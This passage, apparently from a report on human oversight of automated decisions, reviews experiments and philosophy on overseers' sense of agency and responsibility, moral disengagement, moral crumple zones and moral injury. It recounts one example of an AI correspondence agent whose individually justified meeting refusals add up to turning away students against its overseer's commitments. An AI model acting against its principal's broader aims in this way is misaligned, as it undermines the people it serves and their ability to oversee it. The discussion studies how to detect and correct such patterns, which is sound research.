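The manager's questions may gradually shift the reviewer's intentions from protecting claimants to avoiding more questions. Sterz and colleagues expect something similar when overseers have to file a report after each override, and the EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will turn out to be right. The manager created this incentive, so it would be odd to call the reviewer's response to it a defect in her.

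The same difficulty arises in Chiodo and colleagues' account of the 2019 Notre-Dame fire, which involved an alarm system without AI. Chiodo and colleagues list the case under "lacking courage" because the employee who received the alarm called his manager before the fire brigade. But he was working unsupervised on his third day in the job, so a lack of training and authority seems a better explanation.

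The manager should keep asking reviewers why they disagree with the model, because the insurer needs to know. The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override, but it also wants auditors to sample different kinds of outcome. If the manager questioned approvals as often as rejections, approving would no longer be the safe option for reviewers.

Doing all this would be expensive. At five minutes per file, the insurer would need ten times as many reviewers or would have to send them only a tenth of the files. Sterz and colleagues suggest preselecting cases for review, but the selection can miss errors in files that nobody would then check. Showing the reviewer the inputs without giving her any power to act on them would be cheaper, but it could leave her worse off. She would see more wrongful refusals and still have to let them through, which is likely to cause moral distress.

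### Could a bored overseer do the job as well?

Suppose the insurer makes these repairs and hires two reviewers, one who is competent but bored and one who cares about claimants. Sterz and colleagues treat dullness as a threat to self-control and unwillingness as a threat to intentions. A bored reviewer who still reads each file properly therefore meets all four conditions. She would probably be as reliable as her colleague at catching a duplicate claim or a treatment code that didn't match the diagnosis. Caring can also cause mistakes, for instance if a moving letter persuades a reviewer to overturn a correct refusal. Sterz and colleagues mention that overseers in badly designed jobs may even override outputs to feel needed.

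The caring reviewer is better at catching errors that nobody anticipated. A refusal might comply with every rule and still leave a diabetic patient without insulin over a holiday weekend. No checklist covers every case, so the reviewer has to picture what the refusal will do to the patient. *Crisis Governance at the Joints (2026)*, a report on crisis teams that work with drone swarms, uses the word "response-ability" for the capacity to stay perceptually and morally attuned to a situation, which it distinguishes from control and from being held responsible afterwards. It also argues that an interface shapes what operators notice and care about, so a screen that shows only codes and amounts could make even a caring reviewer behave like a bored one.

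Caring also matters when intervening has drawbacks for the overseer. Under the original manager, each rejection led to an awkward conversation, and a bored reviewer who earns the same salary either way has little reason to put up with that. Removing those conversations would narrow the gap between the two reviewers. Moral engagement is therefore most valuable in badly designed jobs, which, according to the five-premise argument, are the jobs that will destroy it.

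Boredom may become harmful over time. When a system has worked well for a long time, overseers can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues think this could be a failure of self-control or a change in what the overseer intends, and over several years it might be hard to tell which.

The EDPS has adopted fitting intentions as a requirement for operators, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should have criteria for overseers' moral character as well as their competence. Character is harder to assess than competence, and an employer could select conscientious people and then put them in a job that wears them down. The premise that oversight requires moral engagement is too strong if it means all oversight. It is more convincing for unforeseen harms and for interventions that require some personal sacrifice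 from the overseer.

### When there is no single action to review

An AI agent's decisions may form a pattern that its overseer would object to, even if there was no single decision the overseer should have rejected. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to students who wanted supervision. The leader is committed to mentoring and would object to this, yet she could have approved each refusal without noticing the pattern.

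The agent tracks the reasons closest to each action but misses the overseer's broader commitments. Baum and colleagues therefore want her advance instructions to include those commitments as well as rules and limits, so that the agent can weigh them when no rule applies. They call these instructions a normative agenda, which she can revise when the records show a pattern like this one.

This only works if the agent can take account of reasons as well as fixed rules, if a person can read its records, and if her revisions take effect promptly. Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet these requirements, and they recommend postponing deployment for high-risk uses that depend on them. They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation produces agendas and inspection records that change nothing, and they acknowledge that an unsupported person could not keep up with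 the work.

Baum and colleagues take a stricter view of responsibility than Sterz and colleagues, although Baum and Langer worked on both papers. They hold that the leader must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. They use "answer" to mean explain and justify, which they insist is different from accepting blame. The philosopher Shoemaker would object that nobody can answer for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the leader had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm.

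Other people may ignore that difference when they assign blame. *In the loop, out of sync* describes an experiment in which 520 people read about an AI triage tool that misclassified a patient, who then died. When the arrangement violated tracking and tracing, participants held the hospital's board and IT staff more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse who operated the tool any less responsible. The study measured outsiders' judgements rather than nurses' feelings, but it suggests that an overseer could give a good answer and still be blamed, a position known as a moral crumple zone.

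The reply to Shoemaker also depends on who writes the agenda. The research leader writes her own, but an insurer that handed its claims to an agent would probably write one for its reviewers. The reviewers would have had no earlier opportunity to take precautions, so the insurer should bear the duty to answer. They would handle the cases the agent referred back, and their influence over the others would depend on whether anyone revised the agenda when they reported a problem.

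## Whether automation weakens the sense of agency and responsibility

People can feel that they have more or less influence than they do. Reviewers, for example, can lose all influence over claims without feeling that they have lost it. The second premise of the argument is that nominal roles weaken the sense of agency, and the sense of responsibility with it. Experiments support this fairly well for roles in which people can see that they have no choice, but less well for roles that leave them something to choose, even when the choice makes no difference.

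### Measuring the sense of agency

The simplest way to measure people's sense of agency or responsibility is to ask how much control or responsibility they felt, but they may report what they think they should feel. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, also note that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each condition differently, even if the conditions all felt the same.

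Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency that avoids some of these problems. When people do something voluntarily, such as pressing a key that sounds a tone, they judge the gap between the act and its effect as shorter than it is. In the original procedure, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and reports where it was when she pressed the key or heard the tone. If the keypress causes the tone, she places the keypress slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than she does when each occurs alone. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) explain in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* that people perceive the gap as longer than it is after an involuntary movement. Researchers therefore treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Many now ask participants to estimate the gap in milliseconds instead.

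Binding is an imperfect measure of the sense of agency. It is very noisy, according to Wen and colleagues, so researchers need many trials to detect a difference. It agrees with people's stated sense of agency in some studies but not in others. It may also reflect the perception that one event caused another, rather than the feeling of having caused it oneself. Limerick and colleagues add that binding may not suit tasks on much longer timescales. These experiments use intervals of a few seconds, whereas a benefits official's signature might stop a payment three weeks later.

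### An autopilot with four settings

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervise a simulated aircraft. None had particular expertise in flying. The software alerted them whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path. The remaining steps were to choose a new heading, set it and engage it, and the experiment divided these steps between person and software in four ways:

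- the participant chose, set and engaged the heading;
- the software chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it;
- the software chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button to engage it;
- the software did everything, and the participant watched.

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the time between engagement and message. After nine trials at each level, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The perceived gap grew longer and the rating fell with each step towards full automation. The two measures were also strongly negatively correlated within individuals, with an average correlation of −0.84, although each person contributed only four data points.

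The third level is the most relevant to oversight. Participants pressed the same button as at the first two levels but had contributed nothing to the command, like an official who signs a cut that software has calculated. Berberian and colleagues infer that choosing and planning an action add to the sense of agency, as does seeing its result. If they are right, giving an overseer a button to press is not enough to restore her sense of agency.

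The study used only nine trials per level, which is very few for a noisy measure. At the fourth level, participants had no keypress to time, so they used a light and a sound to judge the gap, which is a slightly different task. Automation also did not significantly change the perceived gap when the true gap was shortest, at 750 milliseconds, although other studies had found weaker binding at longer gaps. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own window of time in which binding occurs, but that explanation needs to be tested separately.

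The participants also sensed correctly that they had less control at each level. Accurately perceiving that she has very little control does not by itself harm an overseer.

Automation does not always weaken the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a game in which people moved a dot and a computer ignored only their wrong commands. When the dot responded with a delay, which made the game very hard, players felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command. Wen and colleagues report that people feel strongly in control when they reach their goal, even if the movements along the way are unexpected. The effect on an overseer may therefore depend on whether the system helps her achieve her goal.

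### A drone overseer with six options or one

In their drone study, Faas and colleagues varied how many actions an AI left available to the overseer. They preregistered the study, recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. When the drone got into difficulty, for instance in bad weather, a sound signalled that control was passing to the participant. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

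One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI had greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced one. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and with statements about the system and its developer.

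Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those who could choose from two, four or six. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two actions and those with six. Participants with one action also felt that they knew less about the crash and had a weaker causal connection to it. They decided faster and were more accurate in the first nine videos. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two did not improve accuracy.

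The gain in accuracy reveals little about the overseers, because the single action was always correct in those nine videos. Participants could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. More surprisingly, participants with two actions to choose from did no better than those with six. A likely reason is that the AI removed the least suitable actions first, and people would probably have avoided those anyway.

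A system can therefore remove some bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as it leaves them a choice. Removing the last alternative does make them feel less responsible. In this experiment, this was also the only restriction that improved performance, and Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring a human overseer serves any purpose in that situation.

An official who can delay a cut by refusing to sign has more power than the participants who had only one action available, and might therefore feel more responsible than they did.

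Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible "only when they had a meaningful choice". This overstates how meaningful the choices were. The crash that participants rated came in the tenth video, and nobody could have prevented it. Those with two, four or six actions felt responsible even though their choice made no difference on that occasion. This was understandable, because their choices had mattered in the nine earlier videos. But the result suggests that the appearance of choice can be enough to sustain a feeling of responsibility. That casts some doubt on the premise, since an overseer whose nominal role hides her powerlessness may still feel fully responsible for harm she could not have stopped.

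The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants shifted the lost responsibility onto the AI. According to its abstract, their judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between conditions. Its results section reports a significant difference in those judgements between one action and six, but does not clearly state the direction. If people with one action held the AI more responsible, they may have shifted responsibility onto it. If they did not, they assigned less responsibility in total, because their ratings of the developer did not change either.

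Participants rejected every selectable action in fewer than 2% of decisions, but the reported counts are inconsistent. The results section lists 22 rejections with one selectable action, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six, a total of 50, while the discussion gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions. The figure of 2,800 also implies 280 participants, not the 274 in the final sample.

An earlier experiment that Pagliari and colleagues describe found a more gradual pattern. The sense of agency was weakest with one alternative, stronger with several and strongest with the most. The two findings may be compatible, because Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility for a crash. Extra options might make people feel more in control without making them feel more responsible for the result.

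### When the AI only gives advice

Many overseers receive a recommendation but keep full power to decide. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) studied this situation with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators watching a radar grid. If a cadet left an enemy alone, five allies would die. In the difficult cases, an attack put 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies at risk, with a 10% to 50% probability of killing them. The system marked the danger zone around the enemy in every block of trials. In one block it also displayed a risk score, and in another it recommended whether to attack.

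The cadets made every decision themselves, yet their sense of responsibility fell as the system did more. On a scale from −100 to 100, responsibility averaged 84 when the system only marked the zone, 72 when it added the risk score and 59 when it made a recommendation. Neither the proportion of attacks nor intentional binding changed significantly.

People can evidently feel less responsible for a decision while having as much power over it as before. Still, the average rating of 59 is much closer to "entirely responsible" than to "not responsible at all". The binding result also weakens the second half of the premise, that people feel less responsible because they have lost agency. Either the binding measure missed a real change in this sample of 31, or the cadets felt less responsible for another reason, such as sharing the decision with an adviser.

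The same researchers found smaller effects in a similar task with 36 cadets and officers, which added civilians and infrastructure to the possible losses. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI recommendation reduced felt responsibility from 75 to 69 on the same scale. Cutting decision time from 15 seconds to 4 reduced it from 73 to 71. If the small effect of time pressure carried over to claims work, a rushed reviewer would feel almost as responsible as an unhurried one. The researchers cite another of their experiments, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, as further evidence that working with AI reduces the sense of responsibility.

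Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. The studies used a story about a two-member lending team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants who imagined themselves on the team rated their own responsibility 7 to 10 points higher out of 100 when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to the AI's apparent lack of autonomy, since people hold someone less responsible if they think that person could not have acted otherwise.

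The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A person may feel less responsible with an AI adviser than when deciding alone, but still more responsible than with a human colleague. If an insurer replaces one of two human reviewers with software, the comparison with a colleague is the relevant one, and it suggests that the remaining reviewer will feel more responsible. But the participants only imagined the bank's mistake, so their answers may reflect what people expect to feel.

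Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, used a more realistic setting but did not ask participants to rate responsibility. Sixty-two US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then resolved a wartime dilemma with the adviser's recommendations. About half changed their answer after the first recommendation. But in their written explanations, statements that simply deferred to the adviser never exceeded 8%, and they were no more common with the robot than with the human. Most cadets gave moral reasons of their own, which suggests that they still saw the decision as theirs, although people can invent reasons after the fact.

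### Acting under orders

An official whose manager overrules her objection is more like someone obeying an order than someone taking advice. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) studied obedience in groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys. One key gave the victim a real, painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05. The agent chose freely in one condition, while in the other the commander stood beside her and told her which key to press.

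Participants who pressed a key said they felt 89% responsible when they chose freely and 41% responsible under orders. They estimated the gap between the keypress and a tone at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 milliseconds under orders, and the longer estimate implies a weaker sense of agency. Commanders rated their own responsibility at 81.5%, but their time estimates were no shorter when they gave orders than when they only watched.

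Caspar and colleagues conclude from the binding measure, which uses time estimates, that neither the person who gave an order nor the person who obeyed it felt agency for the outcome. An office could have the same problem if an official felt she had only obeyed her manager, who felt he had only given an instruction. However, the study's conclusion depends on trusting the time estimates over what the commanders said about their responsibility.

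A second experiment with 33 women bears more directly on AI oversight, although it involved no AI. The commander's instruction appeared on the agent's screen. Agents felt 37% responsible when they had to follow it and 83% responsible when they were free to ignore it. Being required to comply therefore seems to matter much more than receiving an instruction. An overseer's sense of responsibility may depend heavily on whether her employer treats the software's recommendation as advice or as an order, and a manager who questions every rejection can turn advice into an order.

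It is less clear whether years in a hierarchy change people's sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* reports that orders affected the time estimates of junior cadets differently from those of civilian students. A brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), again found a weaker sense of agency under orders, but no reliable difference in brain activity between military and civilian participants. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* examines the neural basis of a sense of agency and responsibility that survives coercion, so orders may not weaken everyone's sense of agency.

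### Handing the task to an AI

If automation makes people feel less responsible, they may also behave worse when they use it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a game that rewarded lying. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The proportion fell to 75% among people who gave the machine explicit rules, 50% among people who chose data to train it and 15% among people who set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. A second study, which let people choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures.

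The last figure requires caution because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial away from full accuracy as at least partly dishonest. But the main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to tell the machine to lie. The die game supports this, because participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a task about declaring income for tax, they intended machines to declare slightly less of the income (83%) than humans (85%). The vagueness of the instruction seems to have mattered more than the use of a machine. The studies did not establish that people felt less responsible, and questions about moral emotions gave no clear result.

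*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports that people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give someone gave less than those who decided without it. People who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. More surprisingly, people with a stronger concern for others were also more likely to do so. Perhaps they would have felt guiltier about keeping the money and so had more to gain from sharing the decision. Some people may also have involved the AI for other reasons and then held it responsible to justify what they had done.

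The participants in these studies delegated a task and profited from the result, whereas a benefits official usually did not choose the software and gains nothing when it wrongly cuts a payment. The research leader with the correspondence agent resembles these participants more closely, especially if she gives the agent only a broad goal, such as protecting her time.

### Short tasks and small stakes

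Most of these experiments measured feelings during brief tasks, whereas an official may approve an automated system's decisions for years. Nobody could be hurt when a simulated drone crashed or an imaginary bank discriminated. The victims in Caspar and colleagues' experiments did feel pain, but they had consented and knew that everyone would take a turn in each role. Real harm might make overseers feel much more responsible, or give them a stronger motive to deny responsibility. Researchers cannot easily separate these reactions using self-reports, because someone who says "it wasn't my decision" may believe it or may be defending herself.

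More seriously, the experiments do not test the argument's claim that an overseer's many powerless decisions weaken her readiness to act in the few she can change. They compare how people feel with more or less control, without testing whether the feeling persists once control returns. Berberian and colleagues' participants moved between the four levels of automation in random order, and their sense of agency varied with the level they were on. That gives no hint of lasting passivity, but each level lasted only nine trials.

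To test this properly, researchers would have one group of overseers review files for several weeks while their rejections had no effect, then restore their power to change the outcome. They could compare this group with colleagues who had that power throughout. The researchers would have to tell the first group clearly that its rejections now counted. Otherwise, any reluctance to intervene might only reflect a reasonable belief that rejections still had no effect.

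## How a role with little power could injure or numb the person in it

The argument's third premise is that people in nominal roles often become detached, distressed or morally injured. An official who feels less responsible for a benefit cut may simply be judging her role correctly, and need not suffer any of these harms. Detachment and injury seem like opposites, because a detached official feels too little about the claimant while a guilty one cannot stop thinking about her. Psychologists and philosophers have explanations for both, but they developed most of them by thinking about soldiers, executioners and drivers, and only a few have applied them to people who work with AI.

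### How people stop applying their own standards

Most people avoid cruelty partly because they would condemn themselves for it. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argued that people can switch off this self-condemnation without giving up their moral standards. They may describe a harmful act as worthy, play down their own part in it, ignore its effects, or blame and dehumanise the victim. Of these mechanisms, displaced responsibility, diffused responsibility and disregard of consequences fit oversight best, because an overseer's job can provide an excuse for each.

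People displace responsibility when they see their actions as coming from an authority. A benefits official might say, "The system worked it out, and we're told to follow the system." In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Bandura cites, participants inflicted what seemed to be increasing pain on orders from an experimenter who said he took full responsibility. Software cannot take responsibility, but Mensch and Ochasi, in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people may treat an AI as a legitimate authority anyway. An employer that tells staff to follow the software is a more obvious authority. However, Bandura observes that real authorities, unlike Milgram's experimenter, rarely accept responsibility openly. They avoid asking awkward questions, and if the harm becomes public they call it an isolated incident or blame a subordinate. The official may then discover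 that nobody above her had accepted the responsibility she thought she had passed on.

Dividing up the work diffuses responsibility. The official might say, "Another team checks the data, I check the form, and there's always an appeal." Bandura thinks that once such work becomes routine, people focus on doing their own part efficiently and stop asking whether the whole is right. In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1975, participants punished other people's poor performance with what they believed were electric shocks. They chose harsher punishments when the group shared responsibility than when each participant was individually responsible.

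An official who disregards consequences might say, "To me it's a reference number. I never hear what happens to them." Milgram's participants were less obedient when they could see or hear the victim's suffering. Bandura also cites evidence that even a strong sense of responsibility does little to restrain people who cannot see the harm they do. If that holds for oversight, making an official feel responsible for her decisions will not be enough to keep her morally engaged.

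Bandura thinks disengagement is easiest for people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. An official who passes a calculation from the software to the payments office is in much the same position, although her signature makes her part harder to deny.

A disengaged official may still work hard. Bandura distinguishes a sense of duty to one's superiors from a sense of accountability for the effects of one's actions, and an official can have a strong sense of duty without feeling at all accountable for those effects. She might meet every target and take pride in it, so a manager who looked only at her output would see nothing wrong.

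### Taking the blame for a machine

An overseer may feel that a decision was never hers and still be blamed when it goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the paper's analogy, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

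One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

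Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, and the designers had not given the operators the reading they needed. Elish objects that the operators' share of the blame was much larger than their share of control.

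Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer got the blame. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information to fix it, and the press covered the accident immediately. These cases suggest that an overseer who can see a little of what is going wrong may be more exposed to blame than one who can see nothing. If a case reached the newspapers, a benefits official whose screen had shown an unexplained warning might be worse off than one whose screen had shown none.

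Elish studied how the press and official investigators assigned blame, not how the operators felt. Someone in a moral crumple zone might come to believe the accusations and feel ashamed, or reject them and feel angry.

### Devitt's scale from numbness to injury

Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, brings these ideas together in a chapter about soldiers who use AI to select targets. She is more concerned about "cooked apples", good soldiers whose superiors put them in situations where they cannot make decisions properly, than about the few "bad apples" that militaries often blame for civilian deaths. She follows Aristotle in treating moral engagement as a virtue between the vices of moral disengagement, in which a soldier feels no responsibility, and moral injury, in which a soldier feels more responsibility than is reasonable for one person in a large chain of command.

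Devitt describes two ways working with AI could lead to moral injury. A soldier may become an "extreme moral witness", who experiences a target's humanity so intensely that harming them conflicts with the soldier's moral beliefs. Legal safeguards can contribute to this, because checking whether an attack is lawful may involve looking closely at the people it will kill. A soldier may also end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for deaths that resulted from the design of the whole system. Both could happen to a benefits official. She might read a claimant's letters about her children before signing a cut she could not prevent, and an inquiry might later name her as the person who had approved it.

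The idea of the extreme moral witness complicates Bandura's advice to see victims as people, which he thinks is one of the best protections against cruelty. His example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who came upon the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and saw a terrified woman holding a baby, with another child clinging to her leg. Thompson put his helicopter in the line of fire, told his gunner to shoot at American troops if they attacked the villagers, and helped fly about a dozen people to safety. Thompson could act on what he saw, but an overseer who sees just as much and can do nothing about it is a likely candidate for Devitt's first kind of injury.

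Devitt suggests that AI could limit how much disturbing material each operator sees, or spread it across a team. That might prevent injury, but if Bandura is right, too much protection would make disengagement easier. Devitt leaves it to each country and its military to decide how much a soldier ought to see.

### Where the scale breaks down

Devitt's scale shows that an employer has not solved the problem if it relieves overseers' distress by making them numb. But the scale places feelings on a single line even though they can occur together or cause one another.

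Bandura quotes a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair at 126 executions. The guard said it never bothered him while he was doing it, but he would think about it when he got home. Later those thoughts went away, and "at last, it was just another job." This fits Devitt's scale if people can move along it within a day. It is harder to place an official who signs cuts for years without feeling anything, then learns about an eviction and is horrified that she felt nothing. Her guilt is partly about her own disengagement, so it makes little sense to treat guilt and disengagement as opposites.

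Mensch and Ochasi argue that blaming an AI relieves guilt only temporarily, and that people who act against their moral beliefs may later suffer distress and even harm themselves. They offer no new data, and it is a very large leap from accepting a machine's recommendation to self-harm. Their claim that blaming an AI postpones guilt is more plausible. Researchers could test it by following overseers after they leave the job, when they no longer need to excuse the work in order to do it.

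Numbness can also be a defence against distress. Devitt writes that soldiers in impossible roles may rely too heavily on automation to relieve their distress, and may give up their sense of responsibility in doing so. Bandura quotes an arms dealer on how he avoided thinking about the people his weapons would hurt: "You have to blank it off." If overseers do the same, some of those who seem most indifferent may once have cared a great deal.

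Numbness might even be a symptom of moral injury. In a 2025 review, Litz and Walker write that the 2009 account of moral injury proposed loss of pleasure and social withdrawal as symptoms. A flat, uninterested manner at work is therefore hard to interpret without knowing about the rest of the official's life. If she has merely disengaged from her files, she should still enjoy her friends and weekends, whereas an injured official may have lost interest in those too.

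Betrayal is the most serious problem for Devitt's scale. An official whose managers hid a fault in the software may feel hardly any responsibility for the wrongful cuts and still be overwhelmed by the rage and alienation that Shay saw in veterans whose leaders had betrayed them. She would count as disengaged on the scale, because it measures only how responsible she feels. Devitt recognises elsewhere in the chapter that soldiers can suffer moral injury from feeling let down by their own military, but her scale doesn't account for this. It would be better to ask overseers separately how responsible they feel, how much the harm matters to them, and whom they blame.

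### Guilt without control

A powerless official might understandably be angry, but it is less clear why she would feel guilty. MacIntosh (2015) raises the same puzzle about soldiers, some of whom feel suicidal guilt over killings that were morally justified or for which they had a complete excuse.

People sometimes feel guilty because they do not realise how little control they had. In the drone experiment, participants who had several useless options still felt responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented. An official in that position might feel better once somebody explained that her rejections never had any effect. But some people feel guilty even though they know they were not at fault.

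In his essay "Moral Luck", reproduced on the website The Information Philosopher, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Anyone who saw the accident would regret it, but the driver will feel something more, which Williams called agent-regret. People can feel it only about their own past actions, or about actions in which they regard themselves as participants. The driver may want to make amends, even if only symbolic ones. Others will rightly try to comfort him by saying it was not his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

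Williams also mentioned a passenger in the cab, who might share some of the driver's feeling if he thought he could have prevented the accident. Someone who monitors an automated system and can step in is somewhat like that passenger. An official who must sign each cut before it takes effect is more like the driver, because her action leads to the harm. Agent-regret could therefore explain why both the monitor and the official might feel bad about a decision for which neither was to blame.

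However, the comparison with the driver may overstate how guilty an overseer would feel. Zhao points out in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* that people do not feel guilty about every harm they contribute to. The manager who sent the lorry along that road also played a part in the child's death, but might think that part too small and indirect to feel guilty about. An official who is one link in a chain of lawmakers, developers and data clerks might think the same about her own part. If the software would have stopped the payment without her signature, it is doubtful that she helped to cause the harm at all.

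She might still be troubled because her office did it. In *Feeling Responsible*, Ferguson uses "social-regret" for what people feel about a harm they are connected to socially rather than through their own actions. Ferguson thinks this can be a fitting response, which directs attention to what the relationship demands and what might improve matters. Social-regret would apply equally to a colleague in the same office who had never seen the file.

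### Is the guilt a mistake?

One objection is that an official who feels guilty about something she could not control is mistaken, and that the kind response is to correct her. Scientific American reports that clinicians usually address moral injury with standard PTSD treatments, which treat guilt and shame much like other distorted thoughts, and that the guilt often remains afterwards. A therapist might ask the official what she could have known when she signed, which could help her recognise hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by information learned only later. If the error was in data she could not see, the therapist would be right to point that out.

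Philosophers also disagree about whether guilt of this kind makes sense. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, calls it a "peculiar sentiment" because the driver reproaches himself for something he caused but is not morally responsible for. Zhao replies that an emotion is fitting if it represents the situation accurately, so it is fitting to fear a rattlesnake but not a toy snake. On Zhao's account, guilt represents a person as having been involved in something bad, which can be true even if they did nothing wrong. Guilt can also be fitting without being deserved, just as grief is fitting after a death although nobody deserves to grieve.

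Zhao's main example is Darin Strauss, who at 18 hit and killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved in front of his car. The police found him not at fault, and he did not blame himself, yet he felt guilty for decades. Some philosophers would not call this guilt. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, reserves that word for people who are at fault and looks for ways to respond to people like Strauss without blaming them. Sherman (2014), in *Recovering Lost Goodness*, sees the guilt of soldiers who have accidentally caused a comrade's death as a way of taking responsibility that can be admirable even when the guilt is unwarranted.

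Zhao argues convincingly that an official can feel guilty without having any false beliefs about what she did. But a fitting emotion can still be far too strong or last far too long, and then it may amount to moral injury. The argument therefore doesn't show that decades of guilt are good for her, and it doesn't excuse the employer who put her in that position.

Sometimes an overseer is partly to blame. Gray, Nash and Litz (2017), in *When Self-Blame Is Rational and Appropriate*, criticise therapists who assume that guilt must be irrational because it is painful. One of their examples is a soldier whose comrade died while the soldier was not watching closely enough for threats, which is very like an overseer's lapse of attention. They warn that people who play down their share of the blame may feel better for a while but be worse harmed later. They want therapists to help such people accept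 what they did, make amends and consider forgiving themselves.

Their argument applies to an official who had an hour to read a file and never opened it. It is much weaker for one who had ten seconds, because it would be more or less true to tell her that she could not have done better. Many officials will have had some power over some of the files, so a therapist would need to find out what each official could have done before deciding whether to reassure her or help her make amends.

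### Guilt, anger or nothing

Bandura and Shay would both expect a powerless official to feel less guilty than one who could have stopped the harm. Bandura holds that people do not condemn themselves for harm they do not think they caused, so a powerless official may feel very little. On Shay's account, she is likely to feel angry and mistrustful if someone in authority betrayed her and the stakes were high. Williams gives a reason to expect something close to guilt even without power, if she took part.

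Finding that officials were angry would not be enough to show that Shay was right. Bandura counts blaming other people or circumstances as a mechanism of moral disengagement, so an official who angrily blames her managers might be excusing herself. Finding out what makes the anger stronger or weaker would be more informative.

Imagine that the same faulty software has wrongly stopped hundreds of payments in several benefits offices. Managers in only some of the offices knew about the fault. In every office, some officials signed many of the wrongful cuts and others only a few, but none could have prevented any. When the facts come out, researchers could ask the officials how they feel about their managers, themselves and the claimants.

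If Shay is right, anger and mistrust should be greatest in the offices where the managers knew, even among officials who signed very few cuts. If the anger is mainly a way to avoid self-blame, it should increase with the number of cuts an official signed, whether or not her managers knew. If officials who signed more cuts also felt guiltier, despite knowing they had no power, that would support Williams and suggest that powerlessness only partly protects people from guilt.

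The Moral Injury Outcome Scale could measure the officials' shame and mistrust separately, but it cannot identify people who have stopped caring. The researchers would therefore also need to ask whether the officials still thought about the claimants.

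## Evidence from drone crews and content moderators

No study like that has been run in benefits offices, so the nearest evidence comes from two groups who watch harm on screens and work within systems they did not design. Military drone crews watch people for hours or weeks and sometimes kill them. Content moderators review online posts and decide whether they break a platform's rules.

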